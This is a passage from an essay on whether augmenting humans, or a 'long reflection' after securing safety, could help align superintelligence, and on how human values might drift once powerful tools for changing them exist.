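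One reply is that humans are a better starting point than language models, because most people who help a neighbour do it partly because they care about the neighbour. A language model may produce kind answers for reasons unrelated to kindness, and nobody knows what those reasons would lead to in a much more powerful system. Yudkowsky and Soares add that modestly augmented people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and would only need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence rather than become one.

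This answer is good for IQs of 170 or 180, since a few such people have already lived and most of them weren't monsters. It gets weaker as IQ rises further. An IQ of 300 may not be possible with the same brain structure, and there is no record of how such people behave. The plan therefore works only if alignment is too hard for today's best researchers but easy enough for slightly smarter people, and nobody knows whether it is.

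*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* offers another reply, based on the hope that self-knowledge will keep people's values stable. AI developers, by contrast, have to work from the outside on something they barely understand. People know their own feelings better than anyone knows a language model's, but they are often wrong about why they act. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, and nearly all denied that its position had affected them.

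The essay concedes that typical people today are bad at keeping their values when they suddenly gain power. It suggests augmenting a group rather than one person, so that the members can notice when one of them is going astray. That would help against a change in one member but not against a change they all share, and a close group may become loyal mainly to itself. A commenter compares the task to staying in love while both partners change, except that the augmented person would have to go on caring about people who could no longer work with her as equals.

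Going slowly is probably the best safeguard. Yudkowsky and Soares think the human problems are manageable if the people being augmented are visibly altruistic, are augmented slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. They accept that fear of a power grab is reasonable. Their conditions conflict with Benson-Tilsen's assumption that everyone should have access. He assumes this because choosing who gets it would be unfair and nearly impossible to enforce. A carefully selected team might be safer for the alignment problem, but everyone else would have to trust whoever selected it.

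### Reflecting first

MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a different order, which doesn't need augmented people. Ord sets it out in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then work out what kind of future is worth having, and only afterwards make choices it can't reverse. They call the middle stage the long reflection. People would still have jobs and families during it, and the debate might last for centuries.

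The proposal suits how little anyone knows about what a good future would look like. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He has more recently proposed aiming for a state he calls viatopia, from which society can steer itself towards a nearly best outcome. Aiming for that state is easier than describing the best outcome now.

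The conditions in which people reflect on their values can change those values, though. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* gives the example of a generation that grows up without war and would feel differently about courage, loyalty and strangers. Peace would have changed their values before they examined them. It would be absurd to leave wars in place to keep the reflection accurate. The best we can do is probably to make few such changes and notice when we are making them.

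Someone would also have to stop anyone from ending the reflection early, for example by building a superintelligence in secret. An authority strong enough to do that for centuries would be close to the singleton Bostrom described, with the same risk of lock-in. It would need limits on its power and a way for people to replace it, but both would make it slightly worse at enforcement.

Augmentation may need to come before the reflection, because unaugmented people might not be clever enough to settle the hard questions and could waste a few centuries trying. But whether to change what people care about is one of the choices they are meant to reflect on. A sensible compromise would allow adults to have implants they can switch off, and delay engineering children's temperaments until people had argued about it for much longer. Reversibility is still a matter of degree, since Ruth could have switched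 off her joint implant at any time but by sixty had no wish to.

### Value change after superintelligence

People would still face these questions if superintelligence came first. A forum writer considering successful alignment points out that superintelligence would invent the most powerful tools for changing what people want. People could then remove cruelty or prejudice from their own brains, and many would want to, while the superintelligence was trying to give them whatever they valued. The writer compares this to telling a self-driving car to follow a weather-vane fixed to its front, when the car's own motion helps turn the vane.

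The same writer guesses that human values might vary in about a billion independent ways, and expects them to wander at random. This is worrying because a random walk in many dimensions is unlikely ever to return to its start. It is certain to return on a line or a flat grid, but the chance is only about 34 per cent in three dimensions and roughly 1/(2*d*) in a large number *d* of dimensions, or one in two billion if *d* is a billion. As with Gandhi's pills, most people might approve of every step, yet the final society could care about nothing that we would recognise as valuable. The writer puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50 per cent, and expects values to end up locked in at some arbitrary point.

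Counting every dimension of human values exaggerates the danger, because most of them presumably concern things like whether people prefer sad songs, and those don't need to return to where they started. The danger depends on whether something pulls back the few values that matter, such as caring about other people's suffering.

Readers objected that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee the problem. They suggested it could cure some diseases, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off, which would already be better than letting everything valuable disappear. This assumes its makers asked it to protect their values against their descendants' wishes. If they asked it to serve whoever was alive, it would have no reason to interfere. Another reader thought that values change mainly because people discover conflicts among them, so the changes would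 eventually stop and the remaining values would stay fixed. But fashion and convenience also change values, and neither seems likely to stop doing so.

A transhuman phase could give people practice at changing themselves while their tools for doing so were still weak. As implants improved over decades, people would learn which promises to their earlier selves they keep and which safeguards fail. But they might also become so used to changing that they saw nothing to guard against. The forum writer hopes for a middle course, in which values change only for reasons that earlier generations would accept after enough thought. A superintelligence might be able to apply that rule, but its makers would first have to decide how many generations back it should consider.
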